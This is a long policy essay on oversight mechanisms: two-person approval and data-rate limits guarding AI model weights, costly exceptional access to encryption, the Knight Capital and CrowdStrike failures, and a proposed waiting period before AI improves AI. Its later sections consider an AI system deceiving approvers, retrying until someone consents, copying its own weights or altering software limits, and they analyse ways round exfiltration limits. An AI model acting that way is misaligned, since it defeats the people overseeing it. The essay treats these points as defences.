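The reviewer should have no stake in the action and should be able to stop it. Of the four arrangements, only the EU's clearly meets both conditions. Notifying Congress or OMB is still worthwhile, because officials who expect questions will probably be more careful, but it is a fairly weak form of after-the-fact review.

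Finally, if approval is refused afterwards, the person should lose what they gained by acting first. Deletion achieves this reasonably well for data, but it doesn't undo an arrest, and nothing can undo a missile strike. People should therefore be allowed to act before getting approval only when someone can undo most of the harm afterwards. For anything irreversible, a second person should have to agree in advance even in an emergency, as Google requires for its most critical services.

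All of this depends on someone making the request. The FBI promised subpoenas in its letters, and nothing happened when none arrived. The same failure could occur in the EU if an officer starts an urgent search and never contacts the judge, who then has no request to refuse. The simplest remedy is to make the software enforce the deadline. A facial recognition system could stop after 24 hours and lock its results unless someone enters an authorisation that the court's system confirms. An officer who forgot the paperwork would then lose access even if nobody noticed the omission.

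## Model weights and encrypted messages: making misuse slow or expensive

AI companies have to prevent thieves from copying their models, or at least slow the copying enough that somebody can stop it partway. Nobody can make a thief delete a stolen model, whereas a judge who refuses to authorise a facial recognition search can make the police delete the results. A 2018 proposal for encrypted messages relied on expense rather than delay. It would have let governments read a few messages at great expense, but made reading everyone's ruinously expensive.

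### Why a stolen model escapes oversight

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. A large model has many billions of them. Training takes enormous computing power, but anyone who can read the file containing the finished weights can copy it like any other file.

Most of the oversight happens outside the file containing the model weights. When people use Claude through Anthropic, separate classifiers check questions and answers and block some dangerous ones, and other monitoring looks for misuse afterwards. A thief who runs the weights on their own computers avoids both, so Anthropic applies its strictest security controls to the weights. Claude's training would still lead it to refuse some requests, but a thief could probably retrain it to comply.

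The thief could also post the weights online, and the company couldn't delete the copies once thousands of people had downloaded them.

### Two people and a slow exit

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3. The company could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, though it hadn't established that the model needed the protections. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company added more than 100 security controls, two of which use procedural friction to protect the model's weights.

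One is two-party authorisation. An employee who needs access to the weights has to:

1. prove their identity with a physical security key;
2. give a justification;
3. get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request.

The permission then expires automatically. Google gives its engineers temporary access to production systems in much the same way, with similar benefits. Anthropic's plans from October 2024, listed in the public history of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026), included tools that let researchers work without direct access to the weights. Good tools of this kind should make access requests rare enough for the second person to take each one seriously.

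The other control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Such a limit can slow a theft because the weights of a large model fill a very large file, though it could not keep in something as short as a password. Anthropic described these limits as preliminary and experimental. It hoped to lower them until a thief would have great difficulty taking the weights undetected, even after breaking into much of the company's network. It was also still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls generally, which is important here because a thief needs only one machine that is exempt from the limit.

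Both controls are presumably still in place, but Anthropic doesn't name them in its current commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, commits the company to "maintain or improve" its Level 3 protections and notes that the specifics may change. That is reasonable, since a company shouldn't have to keep an outdated control, but it also means Anthropic could drop the second approver without breaking its commitment if it considered the replacement at least as strong. Anthropic hasn't published its speed limits, which is understandable because they could help a thief.

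The strictest limit would be to cut the systems off from outside networks altogether. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) wrote in May that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models for use in isolated environments "in the near future". One of the project's aims was to measure the loss of productivity (Anthropic, *Previous goals*, 2026), but the company hasn't published the result.

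Other laboratories have published less detail in documents of this kind. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that access to the storage holding its model weights required approval from more than one person and expired after a set time. The two competitors have nearly the same procedure, but neither has said how often approvers refuse requests.

### How long a theft takes

The minimum time to copy a file is its size divided by the speed of the connection. For a hypothetical model with 2 terabytes of weights, the transfer would take about 5.6 hours at 100 megabytes a second, so a thief could finish overnight. At 1 megabyte a second, it would take about 23 days.

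The extra three weeks help only if someone is watching. Suppose that on each day of the transfer, someone notices and stops it with probability *d*. The chance that a transfer lasting *t* days succeeds is then (1 − *d*)^*t*. The table gives this chance for the full file at both speeds, and for a copy that the thief has shrunk to a quarter of the size.

| Daily chance of discovery | 100 MB/s, full copy (5.6 hours) | 1 MB/s, full copy (23 days) | 1 MB/s, quarter-size copy (5.8 days) |
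|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 99.8% | 79% | 94% |
| 10% | 98% | 9% | 54% |

Slowing the transfer makes an otherwise near-certain theft unlikely if the daily chance of discovery is 10%, but if the chance is 1%, the thief still usually succeeds.

A company can't assume it will notice a problem within three weeks. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed for eleven months. As far as is known, the gap did not affect the limits on outgoing data. But if those limits failed for that long, a thief would have time to take the weights many times over.

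Decoys can be a fairly easy way to raise the daily chance of discovering misuse. Anthropic's 2024 plans included fake model weights. Honest employees have no reason to open these, so any attempt is worth investigating, whereas an alarm on the real weights would also go off during legitimate work.

Compression shortens the time needed to steal model weights in proportion to how much it shrinks the file. Ordinary compression doesn't shrink weights very much, but storing each number less precisely can shrink them a lot, usually with some loss of quality. Defenders should therefore calculate the delay for the smallest copy that would still be useful, which might take days rather than weeks to transfer.

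Splitting the transfer across several connections helps the thief only if the company limits the speed of each connection instead of the total leaving its secure systems. If each connection may carry 1 megabyte a second and the thief can open 20 of them, the 23 days shrink to about 28 hours. The thief might instead send the file more slowly than the limit allows, to avoid looking unusual. At a tenth of a megabyte a second, the theft would take about 231 days, so the company would need to track the total sent to each destination over months as well as the speed at any moment.

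The limit also has to leave room for the model's answers. A million words of English take up about 6 megabytes, so a service producing a million words a second couldn't work under a limit of 1 megabyte a second. A thief might try to disguise stolen data as part of that traffic. Anthropic now adds digital signatures to all its internal token traffic, and it has built a prototype that checks whether outputs came from a particular set of weights. It developed both to detect tampering with its models, but they could plausibly also make disguised data easier to spot.

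Limits on outgoing transfer speed and expiring permissions reinforce each other. During an 8-hour grant of access, a thief limited to 1 megabyte a second could send out 28.8 gigabytes, or 1.4% of the hypothetical model. Taking the whole model would require 70 grants, each approved by a second person. But a thief who uses the first grant to copy the weights to a less protected machine inside the same environment can send them out later without further approval. The company therefore has to control copying between its own machines as strictly as copying to the outside.

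None of this stops someone from carrying a disk out of the building. In October 2026 Anthropic added physical security at data centres to its goals because it was building more of its own.

### Which insiders count

Anthropic's Level 3 standard is meant to protect model weights from criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and "basic" insiders, but not from states that target Anthropic specifically or from "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic defines a basic insider as someone with no access, even temporary, to systems that process the weights, and a sophisticated insider as someone who has permanent access or can request temporary access. Every employee who is eligible to use the two-party procedure is therefore a sophisticated insider. The procedure still hinders these employees, but Anthropic doesn't promise that its protections would stop them.

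Until 14 May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic widened the exclusion in the same month that it put the standard into effect, which looks like loosening the requirement just before having to meet it.

Anthropic's published reason was that the main risk of catastrophe came from large numbers of people getting an unguarded model. It argued that this was likelier to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably gets past the safeguards, than through theft. It added that relatively few employees could steal the weights, so they didn't change the risk much.

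The point about jailbreaks was plausible in 2025. The point about numbers is weaker, because one thief who posts the weights online can supply everyone else. Even if only a few employees could steal the weights, one of them might be willing to, or might be bribed or threatened into it.

Contractors and business partners are harder to classify. Claude runs partly on computers owned by large cloud companies, whose executives and data centre staff can reach the machines. Critics argue that if these people count as sophisticated insiders, the exclusion covers a large group outside Anthropic, some of whom work for its competitors. If they don't, Anthropic has promised to be highly protected against them, and the critics doubt that it is.

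Anthropic's side replies that "sophisticated" was meant for people with authorised access to the weights. Under that definition, someone at a partner company who has only physical access to the machines would be a basic insider, and the standard would cover them. Defenders add that well-designed cloud systems prevent even their own operators from reading a customer's data, and that outside security firms have tested some of these designs. Critics answer that people with unlimited physical access to computers have long found ways into them.

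The critics' reading of the text is more natural, since the definition mentions access to "systems that process model weights" and not to the weights themselves. They haven't shown, though, that data centre staff could take anything. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders and approval before anyone deploys a model, but outsiders can't check how well these work. Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders and specialists, who evidently thought there was more to do. Their top ten priorities for AI security included hardware that protects weights while a model is running and a tamper-resistant module to hold them.

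Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry go much further than its own standard. Once AI can automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic thinks developers should be able to make a strong case that even a malicious employee with the highest level of access couldn't do catastrophic harm. It expects this to require restrictions on everyone up to the chief executive, whereas the two-person rule for nuclear weapons doesn't bind the president. But Anthropic lists this recommendation among the measures it can't commit to alone.

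By January 2027, it plans to have a central record of all its critical AI development work and to use AI systems to search that record for suspicious behaviour by people and by other AI systems. Hospitals couldn't find enough people to read their access logs, so it is sensible to have software read the record first. Someone still has to investigate what the software finds, including when the suspect is a senior manager.

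### A price for each message

Governments have long asked for exceptional access, the cryptographers' term for the ability to read selected encrypted messages. *A Roadmap for Exceptional Access Research* (Varia, 2018) describes a long-running argument over whether such systems are socially desirable and whether anyone can build them. Wright (2018), in *Crypto Crumple Zones*, complained that the public debate had become a choice between giving the authorities nothing and giving them everything.

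Charles Wright, of Portland State University, and Mayank Varia, of Boston University, proposed a middle option called crypto crumple zones, after the parts of a car that crumple in a crash. The CyberWire's *Crypto crumple zones* (2018) summarises the idea as using economics to limit government surveillance.

An ordinary messaging app encrypts each message with a key so long that nobody could find it by guessing. Under the proposal, the app would make the key recoverable by anyone who did a very large but fixed amount of computing. A government would first have to solve a "gatekeeper" puzzle for a whole set of messages, and then a smaller puzzle for each message it wanted to read. The sender and recipient already have the key, so they would hardly notice the change. No company would have to keep a master key that a thief could steal.

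If solving the gatekeeper puzzle costs *F*, each message costs *c*, and the government reads *N* messages, the total is

*F* + *c* × *N*

and the average cost per message is *F*/*N* + *c*. Wright and Varia estimated *F* at between $100 million and several billion dollars, and *c* at between $1,000 and $1 million. For an illustration, let *F* be $200 million and *c* be $10,000. Reading 100 messages in a terrorism case would cost $201 million, nearly all of it for entry, and the next 100 would cost only $1 million more. Reading a million messages would cost $10.2 billion. Reading a billion, which is still a small part of the world's traffic, would cost about $10 trillion.

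The fixed cost *F* prevents a criminal gang from reading a business rival's message for only $10,000. The per-message cost *c* means that a government that has paid the $200 million must still pay for each message it reads, which gives it a reason not to read everything. With both costs, the average cost per message falls as *N* rises but never drops below $10,000.

A price for each item also discourages careless requests. If every telephone record had cost money, leaving the dates out of an exigent letter would have made the FBI's request much more expensive, and someone in the accounts department might have questioned the expense. Wright and Varia later applied the idea to records of network traffic in *A Cryptographic Airbag for Metadata*. A service provider would choose a difficulty that keeps legitimate investigations affordable but rules out mass surveillance. In his slides on that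 work, Wright (2018) worried that the American government could still demand such records with little oversight.

#### Cheaper computers and rich buyers

Decrypting a message costs less as computing gets cheaper. If the cost of a computation halves every two and a half years, a message that costs $10,000 to decrypt today will cost $625 in ten years, and a million messages will cost $625 million instead of $10 billion. Varia told GCN (2018), a publication on government technology, that he would replace the gatekeeper puzzle every year or two. He wanted puzzles that only law enforcement and states could solve at first and that others still couldn't solve a few years later.

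Replacing the puzzle makes a government pay *F* again for newer messages, but it doesn't protect older ones, because anyone who has recorded them can wait until the old puzzles become affordable. The designers therefore have to set a price that will still be high enough in the last year a message needs to be secret, which could make decryption too expensive for the police today.

A more serious objection is that the price is the same whether a government has good or bad reasons for reading a message. It limits how many people a government can watch, but not whom it chooses. A rich government can afford $10,000 to read a journalist's message as easily as a kidnapper's, and a small police force may be unable to afford either.

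*Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors* (Kleppmann, 2021) describes a design in which each interception would require an entry in a public log, and each entry could cover only one device. A board would check that every entry had a genuine warrant for a named suspect, and it could legally stop abuse. The public could count the interceptions, so a government couldn't hide mass surveillance however much it was willing to spend. The weak point is the board, which has to be independent and do its job, while requiring expensive computation for each interception works even if every official is corrupt. Combining the log with expensive computation might be better than using either alone.

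Some critics reject every version. Camfield, in *Re-factoring the Crypto Debate*, argues that no technical solution can give access only to the "good guys", and that sophisticated criminals will use tools that don't obey one country's rules. The second point is a strong objection to crumple zones, because the criminals whose messages a government would pay to decrypt are probably the ones best able to switch tools. Ordinary users would bear most of the added risk. Wright himself told GCN that the key question was how to persuade technology companies to adopt the idea, and that they would probably oppose a law requiring it.

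### Which costs bind an AI system

The formula *F* + *c* × *N* also applies to attacks that require labour instead of computing. Suppose finding a way into one company takes an expert 40 hours at $100 an hour. A gang with $1 million can afford 250 attempts. If an AI system does the same work for $50, the gang can afford 20,000. Companies that were safe because they weren't worth the trouble are then no longer safe, even though their defences haven't changed.

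According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity*, researchers at Anthropic argued in 2026 that many protections work only by making an attack slow and tedious, and that these fail against a machine that doesn't get tired or bored. They added that barriers that block an attack outright still hold.

Anthropic's own tests show that automation can greatly shorten the search for ways around a model's safeguards. In 2025 the company was partly reassured that universal jailbreaks took experts significant effort to find. In 2026 it built an automated system to look for ways past its biological weapons classifiers and compared it with outsiders who had sought rewards for doing the same. According to Anthropic, the system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the reward programmes had taken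 weeks to months. Anthropic knows its own classifiers better than an outside attacker would, so an attacker using a similar system might need longer.

Requiring elapsed time is different from requiring labour, although both slow an attack. If a task takes 1,000 hours of work, an attacker can run 1,000 copies of an AI system and finish in about an hour. More copies don't get 2 terabytes through a connection any faster if the limit applies to their combined traffic. It has to apply that way, because an attacker could get around a separate limit for each agent by starting more agents. Software can easily wait 23 days, so the delay is useful only for what people do during it. The same is true of the proposed waiting periods between AI models.

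Fees deter an AI agent less than they deter the person whose money it spends. An agent has no savings to protect, so a $100 fee discourages it only if its instructions or training lead it to avoid the cost. A spending cap works better, provided the agent can't raise it or create a second account. Requiring scarce physical resources works better still, because an agent can't press a button on a security key that a person carries, and large amounts of computing power need machines that somebody owns and can switch off. However, an AI system that had gained control of other people's computers could use their computing power freely, so requiring computation would restrain it much less.

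Another person's consent is the hardest requirement for an AI system to meet on its own. The AI can still deceive that person, or keep asking until someone says yes, because the risk of being reported may not deter it as it would a dishonest engineer. The approval system should count refusals and lock the request after one or two, even if the AI rewords it or sends it to someone else.

An AI system might also try to steal the weights. Gekker and colleagues list attacks by AI systems on the computers that host them among the threats that companies should study. Anthropic's physical keys and second approvers should work fairly well against a model trying to copy its own weights. The speed limit is a software setting, so it would work only as long as the model couldn't change it. In 2025 Anthropic was already using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files.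 Only people should be able to approve changes to the code that sets the limit.

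## Speed against control: Knight Capital, CrowdStrike and a proposed waiting period for AI

A limit on outgoing data disrupts an AI company's work fairly little, since the company rarely has a good reason to send its model weights anywhere. Most checks are more disruptive because they delay work that somebody wants done. The delay occurs every time, while the accident that the check guards against may never happen. Managers are therefore tempted to drop a check that has never caught anything, or not to introduce one at all.

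### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, described SMARS's failure in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

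The New York Stock Exchange planned to open a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. The code replaced a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It also reused Power Peg's flag, a setting on an order that determined which feature SMARS ran. The flag would start the new feature on servers with the new code, but it would start Power Peg on any server that still had the old code.

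Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of SMARS and didn't retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would keep trading past the end of an order if it ran.

Knight began installing the new code on SMARS's eight servers on 27 July, a few at a time. A technician missed one server. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second check. Installing the code gradually didn't reveal the mistake, presumably because the exchange's programme hadn't opened and no live orders carried the flag yet.

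Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30 on 1 August, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails gave Knight one more chance to notice the problem, but it hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders that exchanges had already filled. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million a minute. Other investors were also affected, as the price moved by more than 10% in 37 stocks while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them.

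Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account at the open, but several things kept them from stopping it quickly:

- The account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't tell which program was responsible.
- Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, didn't show the limits that applied and fell behind when trading was heavy.
- Knight had no procedure that told staff when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

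The technology team therefore looked for the fault while SMARS was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which started Power Peg on those as well.

The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have revealed the missed server and prevented the incident. That seems right, provided a second technician had checked all eight servers. A second technician who only confirmed the first one's list of finished servers could have missed the same server.

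### Limits that software can enforce

Nobody could have approved Knight's trades one by one, since SMARS was making about 1,500 a second. People have to make the decision beforehand and leave software to apply it. The SEC had already required this in Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which it adopted in November 2010. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block, before they reach the market:

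- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset total of credit or capital;
- orders outside set limits on price or size, whether singly or over a short period;
- orders that appear to be duplicates.

The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the trades were piling up, but hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. Its unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped SMARS almost immediately. Even a $100 million limit would have stopped it in about 40 seconds. If the losses grew steadily, Knight would have lost about $7 million by then, instead of $460 million.

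The rule had applied to Knight for a year by then. Knight's compliance staff had listed its existing controls, confirmed that they worked and concluded that the firm complied, without asking what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In October 2011, another part of the firm had traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million, and Knight fixed only that problem. Its chief executive then signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, without noticing that the certificate didn't say the firm's controls complied. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million, in its first enforcement action under the rule.

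If the trader who hits a preset limit can raise it alone, the limit amounts to a warning, so raising it should also require a second person's approval.

### CrowdStrike's fast route

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that monitors customers' computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. This lets it detect and block almost anything, but an error there can crash the whole computer.

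CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes two ways the company updated this software. New code for Windows went through a long series of tests, including Microsoft's certification programme. CrowdStrike could send out "Rapid Response Content" faster, from the cloud and without releasing new code. This content was data specifying which patterns of behaviour the existing code should look for.

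CrowdStrike had good reason to use the fast route. Attackers keep changing their methods, and a customer who receives a new pattern a day late is exposed for that day to an attack CrowdStrike can already recognise. New data is also usually less risky than new code.

In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a type of pattern with 21 fields, but the code that used it supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm as long as the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, because the software didn't need to read the missing value. CrowdStrike's tests used a wildcard there, and so did the first several updates it sent to customers. On 19 July, it sent an update with a specific pattern in the 21st field, which made Falcon try to read the missing value and crashed Windows.

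The update sent more than 8 million Windows machines into repeated restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of its Windows sensors were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July.

CrowdStrike had checked the update with a program called the Content Validator, which approved the update because the program was also built on the assumption that the code would supply 21 values. Loading the update on a single ordinary computer would probably have exposed the fault, but CrowdStrike had stress-tested this type of pattern only once, with a sample, and did not repeat the test for each later update.

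It now tests every update and releases it in stages:

1. The update first has to pass "canary" testing, a trial that exposes only a few machines to any fault.
2. CrowdStrike releases it to a limited group of machines, called a ring.
3. It waits for a "bake-in" period while it collects data on crashes, false alarms and slow performance.
4. It then moves the update to a wider ring, or withdraws it if something has gone wrong.

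If the first ring had contained 1% of the affected machines, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of 8 million. Machines crashed soon after receiving the update, so a bake-in period of an hour or two would probably have caught the problem.

CrowdStrike also lets customers decide where and when they receive these updates. A bank under attack can install one immediately. A hospital can wait until others have tried it, but waiting only helps if some customers are willing to go first.

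### When a check is worth the delay

Suppose a check has a probability *p* of preventing a loss *L*, and delays the work by *d* hours at a cost of *k* per hour. The check is worth its delay when

*p* × *L* > *k* × *d*

Suppose an engineer wants to make a routine change, such as correcting a spelling mistake on a help page. If a reviewer would prevent a $2,000 problem once in 10,000 such changes, each check is worth 20 cents on average. If approval takes two hours and each hour of waiting costs the company $20, the delay costs $40, or 200 times as much. The company should let the engineer make the change alone and keep a log so that somebody can undo it.

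If a second technician checking Knight's installation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a $460 million loss, the check would have been worth $460,000. A two-hour delay, at a generous $10,000 an hour, would have cost $20,000, so the check would have been worth 23 times its cost. It would have broken even if it prevented such a loss only once in 23,000 installations. In fact, a delay would probably have cost almost nothing, because Knight began installing the code five days before anyone could use it.

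CrowdStrike's case is harder because the cost of delay varies so much. If each crashed machine cost its owner $500, the outage cost about $4 billion. Suppose a staged release takes four hours. On a quiet day, when each hour of delay might expose customers to $100,000 of damage from attacks, staging costs $400,000 and is worthwhile if it prevents such an outage more than once in 10,000 updates. During a fast-spreading attack that does $200 million of damage an hour, staging costs $800 million and is worthwhile only if the update has at least a 20% chance of causing a similar outage that staging would prevent. Few updates are that risky, so CrowdStrike should release an update against such an attack immediately. It needs a fast route for these emergencies, but it appears to have used that route on all other days as well.

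These figures are invented, except for Knight's loss and the number of machines. The chance *p* is usually the hardest to estimate, though tests with planted faults can help. An estimate within a factor of ten is often good enough, because the two sides of the formula differed by more than that for both the spelling mistake and Knight's servers. Amazon reasoned roughly this way when it limited its temporary two-reviewer rule to its most critical retail systems.

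A staged release catches far more crashes in its first hour than in its tenth, so a company should keep waiting only as long as another hour prevents more expected loss than it costs.

The formula can also lead a company to check too little if the company counts only its own losses. CrowdStrike's customers bore most of the cost of its outage, and other traders bought and sold at prices that Knight had distorted. A company will also check too little if it treats a loss that could destroy it as just a large expense. Knight had trouble meeting its capital requirements after August 2012, and it merged with another trading firm within a year.

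### One person to stop, two to restart

The same arithmetic shows why one person should usually be able to stop an automated system alone. If Knight's staff had spent five minutes finding a second person to approve disconnecting SMARS, the firm would have lost about $50 million in that time. If they had disconnected it by mistake, Knight would have lost a few minutes of business and annoyed some customers. Several people on duty should therefore have had the power to disconnect it without asking anyone, and should have been assured that they wouldn't be punished for an honest mistake.

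They would also have needed to know when to use that power. A specific rule is best, such as disconnecting the router if more than $50 million in positions goes unexplained for a minute. Otherwise a junior employee will probably wait for a senior one, even if both have permission to act.

Restarting is different because, once the system has stopped, each further minute loses only some business, while restarting with the fault still in place could do as much damage as the first failure. The person who stopped the system is also likely to be under pressure to restart it. A second person should first confirm that somebody has found the cause and tested the repair.

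Repairs to a running system need a second person for the same reason. Knight's staff made things worse by hurriedly removing good code from seven servers. A colleague might have asked how the old code would respond to the new flag. They should have disconnected SMARS first and then taken their time over the repair.

Sometimes stopping is dangerous. If a ventilator's software behaves oddly, a hospital can't safely switch the machine off until someone is ready to take over by hand. A trading firm that buys one stock and sells another to balance the risk may be more exposed if it stops between the two trades. Such systems need a safe state to fall back on. For the trading firm, this could mean opening no new positions while a person closes the existing ones.

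Stopping a safeguard is dangerous in another way. Removing a faulty CrowdStrike update gets a computer working, but switching Falcon off altogether leaves the computer open to attack. If one person could switch it off, an intruder would need only one stolen account to do the same. Similarly, turning off the AI agent's monitor at 3 a.m., as the engineer wanted to do, would have let the agent run unwatched. The one-person rule should therefore apply to the agent and not to its monitor. If the monitor breaks, the agent should stop too.

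A dishonest employee could still disrupt the business by misusing a stop that one person can trigger. Logging each stop and reviewing it promptly is probably enough protection, because the employee would gain little and everyone would notice immediately.

### A wait before AI builds better AI

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed a waiting period for AI development. Companies already use AI models to help build the next ones. In the extreme case, known as full recursive self-improvement, each model would build its successor without human help.

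*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out five principles for a law on the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models. One would require companies to wait before using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. Amodei suggested a wait of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). A qualified government agency could extend the wait substantially. Safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

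In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, Amodei (2026) made a general argument for slowing down: AI's abilities have been growing faster than companies can make them safe, and risk prevention needs time to keep up. He thinks that models can't yet improve themselves without human help but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to let them. The waiting period is meant to separate this kind of self-improvement from the ordinary use of AI in research, which he considers harmless. He wants a law because a single company that ignored a voluntary rule could endanger everyone.

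Anthropic has adopted a shorter waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this period could grow over time. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

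#### How much delay the wait would cause

A 90-day wait would delay the next model by less than 90 days, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Suppose research goes *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one. During a wait of *w* days, researchers do work that the new model would have helped them finish in *w*/*s* days, so the real delay is

*w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

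| Research speed with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The proposal is attractive partly because people lose little by waiting while each model is only slightly more useful than the last. The wait still has nearly its full effect if self-improvement accelerates sharply, when people would most need the time.

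The loss *L* from a decision of this kind could be enormous and would fall mostly on people outside the company, so even a small *p* could justify a long delay. But *p* depends on what people do during the wait. Amodei's other principles would provide for risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies during that time. Regulators could also block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Without those powers, the company would just start the dangerous work two or three months later.

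The proposal resembles CrowdStrike's staged release, with the riskiest use coming last, and it could fail in the same way. CrowdStrike's early updates worked because none of them tested the faulty field. Similarly, two months of writing emails and fixing software might not reveal how a model behaves when it designs its successor. The exemption for safety work could help, since evaluators could watch the model do real AI research before it works on making models more capable.

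### "Regulatory capture" and other objections

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning large companies would use the rules to keep out small ones. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him objecting to "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and arguing that such rules don't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. In August he had compared an earlier proposal for testing before release to the government offices where Americans queue for driving licences, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He expected models to wait in line while China moved ahead.

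Amodei replies that the rules Anthropic supports apply entirely or mainly to frontier companies. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, disputes this. It claims that draft legislation circulated by Anthropic defines a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 arithmetic operations, whereas laws in California and New York use 10^26 and current frontier models need about 10^27. Companies rarely publish how much computation they use for training, and outside estimates may be much too high, so current models may need less than 10^27. But if the draft does use 10^25, it would cover more companies than Amodei's reply suggests, and Anthropic could answer the objection by raising the threshold.

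Sacks's argument is stronger against audits and risk reports than against the waiting period. An audit may cost a start-up nearly as much as it costs Anthropic. A start-up that makes small custom models has no frontier model to hold back, so the wait wouldn't delay it. The wait would most affect whichever company is ahead, and its rivals could use the time to catch up. A fixed wait also ends automatically, so it can't create a queue unless the agency keeps extending it or must also approve the model, as Amodei's other principles could require.

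Anthropic has a commercial interest in how the law turns out. That is a good reason to make sure the evaluators are independent, but it doesn't show whether the wait would work. Hot Air argues that the outside organisations able to do the evaluations have close ties to Anthropic and its backers. Amodei would allow evaluators to come from the government instead, which would partly meet the objection.

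*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability. Liability makes a company count losses that would otherwise fall on other people, as the delay formula requires. But no court can collect more than the company is worth, and a lawsuit comes after the harm. Amodei wants both liability and new rules, and says that complying with the rules shouldn't protect a company from being sued.

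#### China

Hot Air also objects that the law would bind only American companies. It cites a ranking in which a Chinese model released in November came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Parekh reports that Amodei himself thinks American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If each wait delayed a new model by 45 days and Chinese developers didn't slow down too, that lead would be gone after four to eight generations of models.

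Amodei would protect the lead by tightening controls on chip exports and limiting Chinese companies' remote access to data centres. Those measures may preserve it for a while, but the risk of losing the lead is still the proposal's most serious drawback. That risk is also a reason for the agency to start with a short wait and lengthen it only if the evaluators are finding problems.

#### Too short, or too hard to enforce

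Others think the proposal is far too weak. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, calculates that if Anthropic would lose control after six more generations of models, waiting 14 days for each would delay that point by only 84 days. On the same assumptions, the proposed legal wait would delay it by 360 to 540 days. Both delays would be shorter if researchers kept making progress with the older models. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do, and he criticises Anthropic for not adopting even the longer wait unilaterally. In Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

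Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he believes companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he is confident that companies can build AI safely, or why Anthropic would notice in time if he were wrong.

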